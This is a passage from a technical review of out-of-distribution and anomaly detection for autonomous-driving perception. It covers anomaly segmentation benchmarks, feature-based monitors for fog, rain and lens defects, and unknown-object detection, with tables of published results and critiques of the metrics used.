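Unlike softmax probabilities, these values need not sum to 1, so a pixel can end up with almost no support for any class. RbA, short for "rejected by all", uses this as its score:

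$$s_{\text{RbA}}(x) = -\sum_{k} \tanh q_k(x)$$

Suppose one mask has a value of 0.98 at a road pixel and a probability of 0.97 for "road". The support is 0.95 and the score is −0.74. If the same mask has a value of 0.1 on a mattress and no other mask covers the mattress, the score there is −0.10, which marks the mattress as more unusual than the road.

In Shoeb and colleagues' comparison, RbA had an AP of 87.9% on the obstacle track without outlier training and 95.1% with it. But the approach depends on this type of decoder, and several of its best versions use a network of about 200 million parameters, which Shoeb and colleagues consider impractical for a vehicle's computer.

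### Scores from 2021 to 2026

The first five rows below come from Chan and colleagues' original results. The others come from a comparison that Mu, Chen and Xu published alongside their own detector in *LARAD* (July 2026). All values are AP in per cent on the private test labels.

| Detector | Approach | Obstacle track | Anomaly track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Several networks | 1.1 | 17.7 |
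| Maximum softmax | Network confidence | 15.7 | 28.0 |
| Image resynthesis | Reconstruction | 37.2 | 52.3 |
| SynBoost | Reconstruction, outliers | 70.3 | 56.4 |
| Maximized Entropy | Outliers | 85.1 | 85.5 |
| PEBAL (2022) | Energy, outliers | 5.0 | 49.1 |
| UNO (2024) | Masks, outliers | 93.2 | 96.3 |
| MultiShiftSeg | Generated outliers | 95.3 | 91.9 |
| PixOOD | DINOv2 features, no outliers | 88.9 | 68.9 |
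| LARAD (2026) | Masks, DINOv2 features, outliers | 90.6 | 96.6 |

Maximized Entropy had already achieved most of the gain in 2021 with outlier training. Mask-based detectors and foundation models added roughly another ten points. False alarms also fell, with LARAD reaching an FPR95 of 0.07% on the obstacle track and 2.51% on the anomaly track.

Progress on the filtered Lost and Found images has been much slower. The best AP rose from 83.0% in 2021, with a detector that redraws the road, to 85.1% in the 2025 review, with PixOOD. Shoeb and colleagues nevertheless describe the current benchmarks as saturated and call for new ones with moving and partly hidden objects.

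The obstacle track is also easier than it may appear because it scores only the road area, so a detector can do well by recognising road and flagging everything else there. In a vehicle, another network would first have to find the road area, and the benchmark does not measure that network's mistakes.

### Familiar pasting, unfamiliar roads

PEBAL's 5.0% stands out because PEBAL did very well elsewhere. In *OoDDINO* (2025), its AP is 92.1% on Fishyscapes Static and 58.8% on Fishyscapes Lost & Found. Static resembles PEBAL's training because both use objects pasted onto Cityscapes streets, and Shoeb and colleagues left Static out of their review for this reason. The maximum softmax probability does better on the real objects in Lost & Found (40.3%) than on the pasted ones in Static (26.8%). The resemblance to training cannot fully explain PEBAL's drop, because SML, which rescales the maximum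 logit without any outlier training, also falls from 66.7% on Static to 22.7% on Lost & Found.

Results also depend on the roads in the images. A detector based on embedding density estimates how closely a pixel's internal features match those typical of Cityscapes. Chan and colleagues measured an AP of 61.7% for it on the filtered Lost and Found images, where the streets look like Cityscapes, but 0.8% on the obstacle track, where road surfaces vary. It produced about 34 false regions per image. Unfamiliar asphalt is also atypical of Cityscapes, so the covariate shift across the road outweighed the semantic shift of the object lying on it.

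Newer detectors perform far better on the roads in the obstacle track, but the problem persists on other data. Laskar, Vojir and colleagues (2025), in *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*, tested current methods on a new dataset and found that they still need improvement in new surroundings.

de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2024), in *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation*, tested how much the choice of outliers matters. They used an image generator to draw objects into Cityscapes scenes with plausible lighting and position, and trained three detectors on different outlier sets. One set had the same classes as the usual COCO cut-outs, and another had 25 different classes, such as wild animals and rubbish bags. The table gives AP in per cent on Fishyscapes Lost & Found.

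| Detector | No outliers | Pasted COCO objects | Generated, COCO classes | Generated, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPL | 1.6 | 58.4 | 69.2 | 74.2 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 36.8 | 64.5 | 73.0 | 68.8 |
| RbA | 61.0 | 70.9 | 78.9 | 76.7 |

Changing the classes moved the results by at most five points, in no consistent direction. Replacing pasted objects with generated ones added between 4 and 16 points. On these images, realistic insertion mattered more than a close match in object class. On SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomaly images, however, all three detectors did worse with generated COCO objects than with pasted ones, with RPL falling from 78.3% to 68.0%.

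### Cones, bins and distant boxes

Most of the test objects belong to classes very different from those in the training data. *OoDIS* (Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the objects in Fishyscapes Lost & Found and SegmentMeIfYouCan as rather remote from ordinary street scenes, and contrasts them with CODA, a collection of rare but more ordinary road objects. A sheep on the road has a shape and texture that no Cityscapes class shares, so high scores on sheep are little evidence that a method can detect an unusual trailer.

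Mu and colleagues argue that detectors depend on unusual texture and therefore overlook familiar objects in the wrong place, such as a traffic cone in the lane instead of at the roadside. To train a detector to notice such objects, they made more than 6,000 images by moving background objects in Cityscapes images onto the road. Adding these images to the training data raised AP from 92.1% to 94.1% on RoadAnomaly, an earlier set of web images from which the anomaly track grew. The gain does not establish their argument, because they report no separate result for displaced cones or bins. LARAD also wrongly flagged a carriage and some distant mountains.

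Small objects can reverse the ranking of detectors. LARAD beats PixOOD by nearly 28 points on the anomaly track, but on Fishyscapes Lost & Found its AP is 77.8% against PixOOD's 93.6%, and its FPR95 is 11.58% against 0.54%. Mu and colleagues attribute the gap to the very small, isolated obstacles in those images, which provide little information to a detector that relies on scene layout.

Obstacles that look small to a vehicle's camera are usually far away. At a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a box half a metre wide and high covers 1,600 pixels at 25 metres, 400 at 50 metres and 100 at 100 metres. Braking from 100 km/h at the 4 m/s² mentioned earlier takes about 96 metres, so the detector would have to find the box when it covers roughly 100 pixels. SegmentMeIfYouCan's default evaluation discards any flagged region of fewer than 50 pixels in the obstacle track and fewer than 500 in the anomaly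 track. As Shoeb and colleagues object, this filtering hides a detector's ability to find small debris and leaves scattered false alarms unpenalised.

### Counting objects instead of pixels

A detector can mark nearly all unknown pixels and still miss most of the objects. If a test contains one deer that covers 40,000 pixels and nine boxes that cover 200 each, a detector that marks the whole deer and none of the boxes finds 96% of the unknown pixels but only one object in ten.

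Chan and colleagues therefore also count connected regions. Maximized Entropy had an AP of 85.1% on the obstacle track, yet it missed 136 of the 388 obstacles even though an overlap of just over 25% counted as a hit. The gap remains in newer detectors. Shoeb and colleagues list the F1 score, which is lowered by both missed and false regions and is 100% when there are none. RbA has the highest AP in their table (95.1%) but an F1 score of 57.4%. A detector based on the Segment Anything Model, a foundation model that outlines whole objects, has a lower AP (92.0%) but a much higher F1 score (78.4%).

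OoDIS is stricter because it requires a separate outline for every object. To provide these outlines, Nekrasov and colleagues relabelled the images of Fishyscapes Lost & Found and both SegmentMeIfYouCan tracks. In the anomaly track, 262 connected regions became 739 objects, largely because a flock of sheep can form a single region. AP here instead measures how well a detector finds and outlines individual objects, averaged over required overlaps from 50% to 95%.

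| Object size | UGainS | Mask2Anomaly | U3HS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 pixels | 8.50 | 1.32 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 pixels | 34.43 | 30.29 | 0.08 |
| Over 10,000 pixels | 17.41 | 32.19 | 0.05 |
| All objects | 25.19 | 13.73 | 0.19 |

UGainS takes its pixel scores from RbA and passes the suspicious areas to the Segment Anything Model. On the obstacle images it reached 27.2% for objects, compared with RbA's 95.1% for pixels. Mask2Anomaly reached 17.2% for objects, compared with 93.2% for pixels. The gap is partly due to how the scores are defined, since a detector that marks two touching boxes as one region can label every pixel correctly but fail to separate the objects. OoDIS also appears to include 85 night and storm images that Chan and colleagues left out of their main results. Neither difference explains the drop on small objects. The box in the half-metre example falls below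 1,000 pixels at about 32 metres.

When Nekrasov and colleagues required boxes instead of outlines, UGainS's AP fell to 11.1%. It found an average of 41.5% of the objects across the required overlaps, with badly placed boxes counted as misses. By December 2024, the top entry for boxes on CodaLab's *OoDIS* (2024) leaderboard had reached 36.2%. Nekrasov and colleagues cite tests in which open-vocabulary object detectors, which search for whatever a text prompt describes, clearly outperformed conventional detectors designed for unknown objects.

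UGainS also produced about 12 boxes per image, although the images contain only about two labelled objects on average. Nekrasov and colleagues had deliberately set low thresholds, so this is not the false-alarm rate a driver would experience. A vehicle in service needs one fixed threshold, but SegmentMeIfYouCan's default evaluation picks the threshold that works best on the test labels. Developers rarely have enough labelled unknown objects to do the same. Shoeb and colleagues warn that with some detectors, a slight change in the threshold has a large effect on the results.

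## Light fog, real rain and small camera defects: monitors that judge the whole image

Fog, darkness and a dirty lens alter most of the picture, so a monitor can detect them with one score per image instead of one per pixel. Most of these monitors compare an image's features, often computed by a separate network, with those of the training images, and don't use the perception network's output. In one broad test, the best monitor flagged every image with dense synthetic fog but missed about a third of those with light fog.

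Keser, Orhan and colleagues ran that test with 19 networks from four families of vision foundation models in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025). They present whole-image scores as a complement to anomaly segmentation, which has to avoid false alarms on about two million pixels per image. Their monitors need no access to the perception network, which a supplier may keep secret. The monitors also need no examples of fog during training, although the paper describes using a few unusual images to set the alarm threshold.

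### Distance and density in feature space

A foundation model turns an image into a feature vector $f$, which in these tests contains 512 to 1,536 numbers. Images with similar content and appearance should have similar vectors. *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image* (2024) distinguishes between detectors that measure how far $f$ is from the training vectors $f_1, \dots, f_n$ and detectors that estimate how densely those vectors fill the region around $f$.

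Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors:

$$\cos(f, f_i) = \frac{f \cdot f_i}{\lVert f \rVert \, \lVert f_i \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Length has no effect, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of 1. A monitor can average an image's similarity to all the training images or, much faster, compute its similarity to their mean vector once.

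The Mahalanobis distance also takes into account how the features normally vary together. With mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, it is

$$D(f) = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f-\mu)}$$

Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. An image that is one unit above average on both has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.0. An image that is one unit above average on the first and one unit below on the second has a distance of 4.5, although both images are the same straight-line distance from the mean. The second image is more unusual because the two features normally rise and fall together.

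A nearest-neighbour detector uses the distance to the $k$-th closest training vector, $f_{(k)}$:

$$D_k(f) = \lVert f - f_{(k)} \rVert$$

With $k = 50$, a few odd training images cannot make a similar new image look ordinary. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the training data, but the monitor must store and search all the vectors.

A Gaussian mixture model describes the training vectors as $K$ overlapping clusters, for example one for sunny streets and another for overcast ones:

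$$p(f) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \, \mathcal{N}(f \mid \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the weight of cluster $k$ and $\mathcal{N}$ is a Gaussian density. With a single cluster, the model ranks images exactly as the Mahalanobis distance does. The number of parameters grows quickly. One cluster over 1,024 features has about 526,000 parameters, but Cityscapes has only 2,975 training images.

A normalizing flow can represent more complicated shapes. It learns a reversible function $g$ that maps the training vectors onto a standard bell curve, and then corrects for how much $g$ stretches the space around $f$:

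$$\log p(f) = \log \mathcal{N}(g(f) \mid 0, I) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial g}{\partial f} \right|$$

If a single feature averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the flow can learn $g(f) = (f - 2)/0.1$. A value of 2.3 then maps to 3, where the density is one ninetieth of its peak. Each layer of Keser and colleagues' flow leaves half the features unchanged and uses them to calculate how to stretch and shift the other half. This keeps the function reversible and makes the correction easy to compute.

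### What the monitors accepted

Keser and colleagues fitted these models to the Cityscapes training images and treated its validation images as ordinary. For normalizing flows on five of the networks, the table gives FPR95, the share of unusual images that the monitor accepts. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions. DINO, like DINOv2, learned from unlabelled pictures, and Grounding DINO is an open-vocabulary object detector. The rest of each name identifies the network's architecture. The first four conditions are synthetic, and the last four are real images from ACDC.

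| Features | Light fog | Dense fog | Lens flare | Drops on lens | Real fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO SwinB | 0.36 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| CLIP RN50x64 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
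| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.38 |

Every network in the table detected dense fog much better than light fog. A monitor that guessed at random would accept 95% of the foggy images, so DINOv2, which accepted 88% of the images with light fog, is close to useless there. Even the best combination tested by Keser and colleagues missed more than a third of the lightly fogged images, although they conclude that their method reliably detects "subtle covariate changes".

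They also identified that combination by comparing 19 networks and five statistical models on the test data, so a developer who had to choose in advance could easily have done worse. With the same Grounding DINO features, a Gaussian mixture accepted 79% of the light-fog images, and a monitor using similarity to the mean vector accepted 84%.

DINOv2's poor results are surprising because its features won the BRAVO challenge. They may be poor because its training rewards similar features for differently altered copies of the same picture. Features that barely change in fog help a network label the street, but they also make the fog harder for a monitor to detect. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) similarly reports that noise and blur have relatively little effect on how well detectors built on models like CLIP recognise unfamiliar content. But this kind of training cannot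 be the whole explanation, because DINO's training also rewards similar features and DINO did much better.

### How light the light fog was

Keser and colleagues label the two fog strengths 0.05 and 0.2, which do not match the dataset they used. Foggy Cityscapes adds fog to a clear image with a standard optical model:

$$I = R\,t + L\,(1 - t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta \ell}$$

$R$ is the pixel's colour without fog, $L$ is the colour of the fog, $\ell$ is the distance to the object and $\beta$ sets the fog's density. Visibility is the distance at which $t$ falls to 5%, which is $2.996/\beta$.

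Keser and colleagues report fog coefficients of 0.05 and 0.2, but they most likely misplaced a decimal point and used 0.005 and 0.02. Those values correspond to visibilities of about 600 and 150 metres, rather than 60 and 15. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017), which introduced the dataset, lists coefficients of 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06 per metre. The download page, ETH Zurich's *SFSU synthetic*, offers only the first three.

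The results fit this reading. If visibility were 15 metres, a car 30 metres ahead would keep only 0.25% of its contrast, and probably no monitor would accept 70% of such images. With the corrected values, a pedestrian 100 metres away keeps 61% of their contrast in the light fog and 14% in the dense fog.

*Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) notes that meteorologists use the word fog only when visibility is below 1 kilometre. Thin mist with a visibility of 2 kilometres is closer to clear weather than anything in this test, including the light fog, so a monitor would presumably miss more of it.

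Synthetic fog can also make a monitor look better than it is. The fog's density at each pixel depends on an estimated distance, and *SynFog* (2024) points out that errors in these distances leave holes and discontinuities in Foggy Cityscapes. A monitor may react to these flaws, which real fog does not have.

### Drops on the lens and wet roads

Grounding DINO with a flow caught every image with synthetic drops on the lens but accepted 35% of the real rain images. Keser and colleagues suggest that the networks are more sensitive to disturbances at the camera than to changes in the scene. A simpler explanation is that the ACDC rain images, according to their appendix, show conditions after rain, such as wet roads, and not falling rain.

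CLIP does not follow the pattern either. CLIP RN50x64 accepted 47% of the images with synthetic lens flare but only 3% of those with real snow. When Keser and colleagues paired it with a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the training vectors, the pair accepted just 14% of the wet-road images. No combination was best for every condition.

For the ACDC results, Keser and colleagues instead fitted this monitor to ACDC's own clear-weather images, according to the fuller version of the paper. The conference version gives identical figures but describes the Cityscapes set-up. Each bad-weather image in ACDC has a clear counterpart from the same place, which removes most differences in camera and location, so the monitor has to detect the weather. In this stricter test, it still caught more than 90% of the images in real fog, snow and darkness with Grounding DINO features.

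Keser and colleagues did not measure how well a perception network segments the wet streets, so accepting them may not have been a mistake.

### Why most standard scores missed dense fog

Keser and colleagues also tested seven established scores on a segmentation network with a ResNet-50 backbone, trained on Cityscapes. The table includes five of these scores and two of the flow-based monitors.

| Score | AUROC, Lost and Found | AUROC, dense fog | FPR95, dense fog |
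|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Maximum logit | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Entropy | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| GradNorm | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| Flow, ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Flow, Grounding DINO SwinB | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The energy score did no better than guessing. GradNorm, which measures how strongly the network's weights would change if it had to give all classes equal probability, detected 94% of the foggy images. But its AUROC was only 0.45 on street scenes with synthetic objects inserted. Keser and colleagues infer that GradNorm responds more to distortions of the whole image than to single objects.

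The weak results are weaker evidence against these scores than they seem, because most of the scores were designed for classifiers, which make one prediction per image. A segmentation network makes one prediction per pixel, and the result depends on how the tester combines them. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) adds that scores based on logits mainly capture unfamiliar classes and do not reliably measure imaging conditions. Such scores are therefore poorly suited to detecting fog on a street where the cars are familiar.

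Results on Foggy Cityscapes also give direct evidence that the set-up matters. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (October 2025), Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann computed nearest-neighbour distances in the features of another segmentation network trained on Cityscapes. They reached an AUROC of 0.85 on light, medium and dense fog combined. Keser and colleagues' nearest-neighbour score reached 0.57 on dense fog alone, which should have been easier to detect.

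Schmidt and colleagues confirmed that averaging a segmentation network's uncertainty over all pixels works badly. For U3HS, one of two networks they tested, this average had an AUROC of 0.10 on Indian roads, because the network was usually *less* uncertain there than on Cityscapes. Reversing the score would give 0.90, but a developer without unusual test images would have no reason to reverse it. Schmidt and colleagues blame both the averaging, which hides where the uncertainty lies, and the uncertainty estimates, which were designed to find small unknown objects.

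Foundation models account for only part of the advantage over the standard scores. A flow on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet reached 0.93 in dense fog. The foundation models' broader pretraining mattered more for unfamiliar objects. On the street scenes with synthetic objects, a flow on a SwinB network trained on ImageNet accepted 53% of the images, while one on Grounding DINO's SwinB accepted 2%. But an image generator inserted those objects and may have left traces that a sensitive monitor can detect.

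Small differences in these results deserve little weight, because Keser and colleagues report two different AUROCs for the same monitor in dense fog. CLIP's ResNet-50 with a flow reaches 0.86 in their comparison with the standard scores but 0.94 in their full results.

### Familiar-looking images from Indian roads

Keser and colleagues used the Indian Driving Dataset to test whether their monitor's scores coincide with perception errors. They used Grounding DINO features and a flow to rank the images by how well they fitted the Cityscapes distribution, and kept only the best-fitting ones. They then measured the accuracy (mIoU, in per cent) of three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes.

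| Indian images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.6 | 45.9 | 34.2 |
| Most familiar 75% | 44.7 | 46.8 | 35.4 |
| Most familiar 50% | 46.9 | 48.4 | 36.6 |
| Most familiar 25% | 49.4 | 50.5 | 38.4 |

Accuracy rose at every step for every network, so the score contains some information about errors, but the gain was small. For ResNet-50, discarding three quarters of the images closed only about a tenth of the gap to perfect accuracy. Average accuracy per class hardly changed between the last two steps and fell slightly for two of the networks.

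The same monitor separates Indian images from Cityscapes almost perfectly, with an FPR95 of 0, so at the usual threshold it would also reject nearly all of the "most familiar" quarter. In a car, it would raise an alarm on practically every Indian street, however well the network segmented it.

Keser and colleagues do not compare their ranking with one based on the segmentation network's own confidence, so it is unclear whether the separate monitor adds anything. They also acknowledge that discarding an image amounts to assuming a flawless handover to a flawless backup driver.

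Earlier work also found that distance from the training data can be a poor predictor of errors. *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification* (2021) tested how well detectors could predict classification errors on photographs with 19 types of corruption. The Mahalanobis distance did poorly on every dataset. On photographs of food, Monte Carlo dropout performed best, and a cosine score was almost as good.

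Distances can be more useful when they apply to single pixels rather than whole images. *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) tests three segmentation networks, all trained on Cityscapes, on four driving datasets. Rejecting pixels with a large Mahalanobis distance sharply reduced the risk of wrong labels, even on datasets the networks had never seen, but it left fewer pixels with a label. A planner can treat a rejected patch of road with caution and still use the rest of the image, but it has no labels to use if the whole image is rejected.

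### Near-perfect detection of other datasets

Schmidt and colleagues provide the best evidence that detectors can catch small shifts as well as large ones. They fitted a Gaussian mixture to the features of U3HS on Cityscapes and tested it on several other datasets. The AUROC was 99.8% on Indian roads, which they treat as a major shift, and 99.9% on A2D2, a German dataset that they treat as a minor shift. Nearest neighbours did equally well on both.

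The monitor flagged German streets in A2D2 as easily as Indian ones, although German streets should look much more like those in Cityscapes. The camera is a likely reason. A2D2 was recorded from a different vehicle, with a different lens and image processing, and Cityscapes images show the bonnet of the recording car along the lower edge. A whole-image monitor could use any of these differences without responding to the street itself. Schmidt and colleagues did not test the camera and the location separately.

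Foggy Cityscapes lacks these clues because its images are altered copies of Cityscapes images, and the AUROC there fell to 84.5%. The ACDC results show a similar contrast. Schmidt and colleagues reached 99.9% when comparing ACDC with Cityscapes. Keser and colleagues compared ACDC's bad-weather images with its clear-weather images, and their Grounding DINO flow reached 89% on the wet roads. The two teams used different features, so the comparison is only suggestive.

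A manufacturer normally trains its network on images from its own cameras, so images captured in service lack the camera differences that help a monitor distinguish one research dataset from another. Near-perfect results between datasets may therefore be a poor guide to how well the monitor detects fog on a familiar route.

### Whether missing light fog does any harm

Schmidt and colleagues defend their weaker results in fog by arguing that light fog is hard to detect because it is close to ordinary data, and that it reduces segmentation accuracy only slightly. They compared detection with segmentation accuracy at three fog strengths. P2F is their second network.

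| Visibility | AUROC | Clear images flagged when the monitor catches 95% of foggy ones | mIoU, P2F | mIoU, U3HS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 m | 0.68 | 84% | 75.8 | 58.8 |
| 300 m | 0.87 | 45% | 73.6 | 56.2 |
| 150 m | 0.99 | 7% | 68.5 | 51.9 |

The third column is their FPR95, which appears to count false alarms, unlike Keser and colleagues' figure. If it counted missed foggy images, the value for all three strengths combined would be the average of the three, or 45%, but they report 64%.

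Detection improves as accuracy falls. Schmidt and colleagues report correlations above 0.9, but these are based on only three fog strengths. The comparison also omits accuracy in clear weather, so it does not show how much the lightest fog reduces accuracy. In addition, mIoU gives little weight to a distant pedestrian, who loses far more contrast in fog than the nearby road does.

Their own obstacle experiment weakens the argument further. They added the same fog to Lost and Found and measured how well both networks detected the obstacles. Average precision (AP) and false alarms on ordinary pixels are percentages.

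| Visibility | AP, U3HS | False alarms, U3HS | AP, P2F | False alarms, P2F | Monitor's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 55.8 | 26.1 | 66.6 | 16.8 | – |
| 600 m | 51.7 | 45.4 | 67.6 | 16.0 | 0.61 |
| 300 m | 49.6 | 43.8 | 68.2 | 15.3 | 0.70 |
| 150 m | 50.1 | 40.8 | 69.6 | 17.6 | 0.88 |

The lightest fog raised U3HS's false alarms from 26% to 45% of ordinary pixels (at a threshold that catches 95% of obstacle pixels), and denser fog made them no worse. The monitor barely distinguished images with this light fog from clear ones. P2F was largely unaffected, and its AP rose slightly in fog. Missing light fog can therefore be harmless for one network and harmful for another, even though both were trained on the same streets.

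The monitor was also less sensitive to fog here than on Cityscapes, with an AUROC of 0.70 instead of 0.87 at 300 metres of visibility. The clear Lost and Found images presumably served as the ordinary ones in this test. They already differ slightly from the Cityscapes images that the monitor was fitted to, which makes light fog harder to detect. A monitor in use would have the same problem whenever the car drives through a new but unremarkable town.

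### Single pixels and faint noise

Image sensors develop faulty pixels as they age, and changes too small for a person to notice can have a large effect on detectors. *On the Robustness of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Camera-based Systems*, presented at the Asilomar conference in October 2024, covers sensor degradation, dirt on the lens, bad weather and motion blur. All the detectors tested had weaknesses, and altering even a single pixel could noticeably change their performance.

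A dead pixel might change a detector's performance either by pushing the scores of ordinary images over the alarm threshold or by shifting the score of an unusual image so that the detector accepts it. So a threshold engineers set with a new camera may no longer suit the same camera some years later.

Schmidt and colleagues also tested faint noise, with standard deviations from 0.001 to 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, even the strongest noise typically changes a pixel by less than 3 of 255 brightness levels. Their monitor's AUROC almost always rose as the noise increased, so the monitor was sensitive to nearly invisible changes. They don't report the AUROC values, however, so it may not have detected these changes reliably. It did not reliably detect the small white boxes mentioned earlier.

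The visible size of a change is therefore a poor guide to how far it moves an image's features. Noise affects every pixel, and its effects can add up across the network. The effect of a small box disappears when a monitor averages features over the whole image, as Schmidt and colleagues' monitor does.

Similar-looking defects can also have different effects. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) warns that an object detector that copes with synthetic Gaussian blur may still fail when the camera is out of focus or moving, because those blurs depend on depth and motion. The same could be true of monitors, so one that does well on synthetic raindrops may still do poorly on real ones.

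The choice of method also matters for small changes. A study presented at a software-testing conference in April 2026 compared nine detectors on simulated and real driving images, using three weather effects and four adversarial attacks, which are small changes calculated to mislead a network. Distance-based detectors did best overall and were the most consistent, with density-based detectors close behind. Detectors that redraw the image were less reliable. Keser and colleagues' results support this last finding. On images with drops on the lens, features from their autoencoders, which compress an image and redraw it, never gave an AUROC above 0.63.

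### Using more than one image

Each of these scores applies to a single image, but a car's camera records many per second. Keser and colleagues' most successful network, Grounding DINO's SwinB, processed about 16 full-size images per second on a data-centre graphics processor. At that rate, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of ordinary images would produce almost one false alarm per second. A usable monitor therefore has to combine results from several images before it slows the car.

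Combining images could also help with light fog, because it lasts for minutes. A flow on DINOv2 features had an AUROC of 0.59 in light fog. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, fog shifts the average score by about a third of a standard deviation. Averaging 100 independent images would make random variation ten times smaller, and the monitor would then miss about 6% of the foggy stretches instead of nearly 90% of the foggy images.

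The gain would be smaller in real driving, because consecutive images are almost identical and 100 independent ones would have to come from a long stretch of road. Averaging also does not remove lasting differences, such as a new town or a different season, which can shift the score as much as thin fog does. A long average would come too late for a mattress that appears three seconds before impact. Schmidt and colleagues leave the use of image sequences to future work.

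## Objects that resemble known classes: tests on cameras and lidar

A whole-image monitor can flag an unusual scene, but it can't identify which object makes the scene unusual. Many OOD detectors therefore score each box that an object detector draws. In tests of these detectors, resemblance to a known class can help, because an object detector that has learned to find horses is more likely to draw a box around a zebra.

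### A wrong label or no box

An object detector usually proposes about a thousand boxes per image and keeps those above a confidence threshold, which developers normally choose to maximize accuracy on known classes. The OOD detector then scores only the remaining boxes and applies its own threshold, set to accept 95% of known objects.

An object detector may mislabel a camel as, say, a "horse", or miss it entirely. The OOD detector can still flag a wrong label, but if the object detector draws no box, the OOD detector has nothing to score. Training makes missing boxes more likely, because an object detector learns to treat everything outside its classes as background.

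Failing to detect an object is often more dangerous than misclassifying it, because a vehicle that mistakes a camel for a horse will probably still brake, even if it predicts the animal's movements badly.

### What the older benchmark left out

*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) examined the benchmark that most work on this task had used since 2022. The benchmark's object detectors are trained on either Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 classes, or BDD100K, a driving dataset. The test images come from COCO and the similar Open Images, and are supposed to contain none of the training classes. The benchmark therefore counts every box the object detector predicts in a test image as an error that the OOD detector should catch.

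Montoya and colleagues found known classes in the test images, with people or parts of people in 106 images and dining tables in 142. The original labels often named only the cutlery and the food. In those images, the benchmark could penalise an OOD detector for accepting a correct box around a person.

A bigger problem was that Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector, drew no boxes in 59% of the Open Images pictures and 45% of the COCO pictures after training on BDD100K. The published AUROC and FPR95 values for Open Images therefore covered only about 40% of the pictures. In one example, the object detector misses all the camels in a picture and reports a car that isn't there. An OOD detector that flags the "car" still gets full credit.

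### Near, far and farther objects

Montoya and colleagues removed the overlapping images, added new ones and sorted the images by how much the objects differ from the training classes. For object detectors trained on Pascal VOC, the near split includes zebras (close to horses), foxes (close to dogs) and laptops (close to televisions), and the far split contains the remaining classes. For detectors trained on BDD100K, all the test images form a single "farther" split because they were further from the training data in a comparison of image features. The benchmark has 7,767 images.

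They also borrowed measures from open-set object detection, a neighbouring field in which the object detector itself has to find unknown objects. Two of them use the number of labelled unknown objects, $N$:

$$\text{unknown recall} = \frac{N_{\text{flagged}}}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{nOSE} = \frac{N_{\text{mistaken}}}{N}$$

nOSE stands for normalized open-set error. $N_{\text{flagged}}$ is the number of objects that have a well-placed box and an OOD alarm. $N_{\text{mistaken}}$ is the number that have a well-placed box but that the system accepts as a known class. A box is well placed if its overlap with the true box is at least half of their combined area. Objects in neither count have no well-placed box.

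On average, the systems correctly flagged about 14% of the near objects. They flagged about 3% of the farther objects with most scores, and about 9% with scores based on the network's internal features, such as the Mahalanobis distance. Near objects were also the most likely to be mistaken for a known class.

The table shows COCO results for three object detectors, each with a score that worked fairly well for it. GEN is a variant of entropy. All values are percentages of the unknown objects, and the last column is the remainder.

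| Object detector and score | Split | Flagged as unknown | Taken for a known class | No well-placed box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, energy | Near | 24.8 | 16.0 | 59.2 |
| | Far | 9.9 | 9.8 | 80.3 |
| | Farther | 3.0 | 2.0 | 95.0 |
| YOLOv8, GEN | Near | 16.5 | 27.2 | 56.3 |
| | Far | 10.1 | 14.2 | 75.7 |
| | Farther | 1.7 | 3.9 | 94.4 |
| RT-DETR, Mahalanobis | Near | 22.8 | 0.9 | 76.3 |
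| | Far | 6.6 | 0.7 | 92.7 |
| | Farther | 25.0 | 0.2 | 74.8 |

A better OOD score can move objects from the fourth column to the third, but it can hardly change the last column. Between 55% and 60% of the near COCO objects had no well-placed box, whichever score Montoya and colleagues combined with the standard Faster R-CNN.

### Easier to find, not always harder to tell apart

In image classification, unknown classes that resemble known ones are usually harder to recognise as unknown. This pattern partly reverses in object detection, because a classifier labels every image, while a detector must first find the object. Resemblance to a known class helps it do so. A zebra looks enough like a horse for the detector to draw a box around it, but the detector treats a more exotic object as background.

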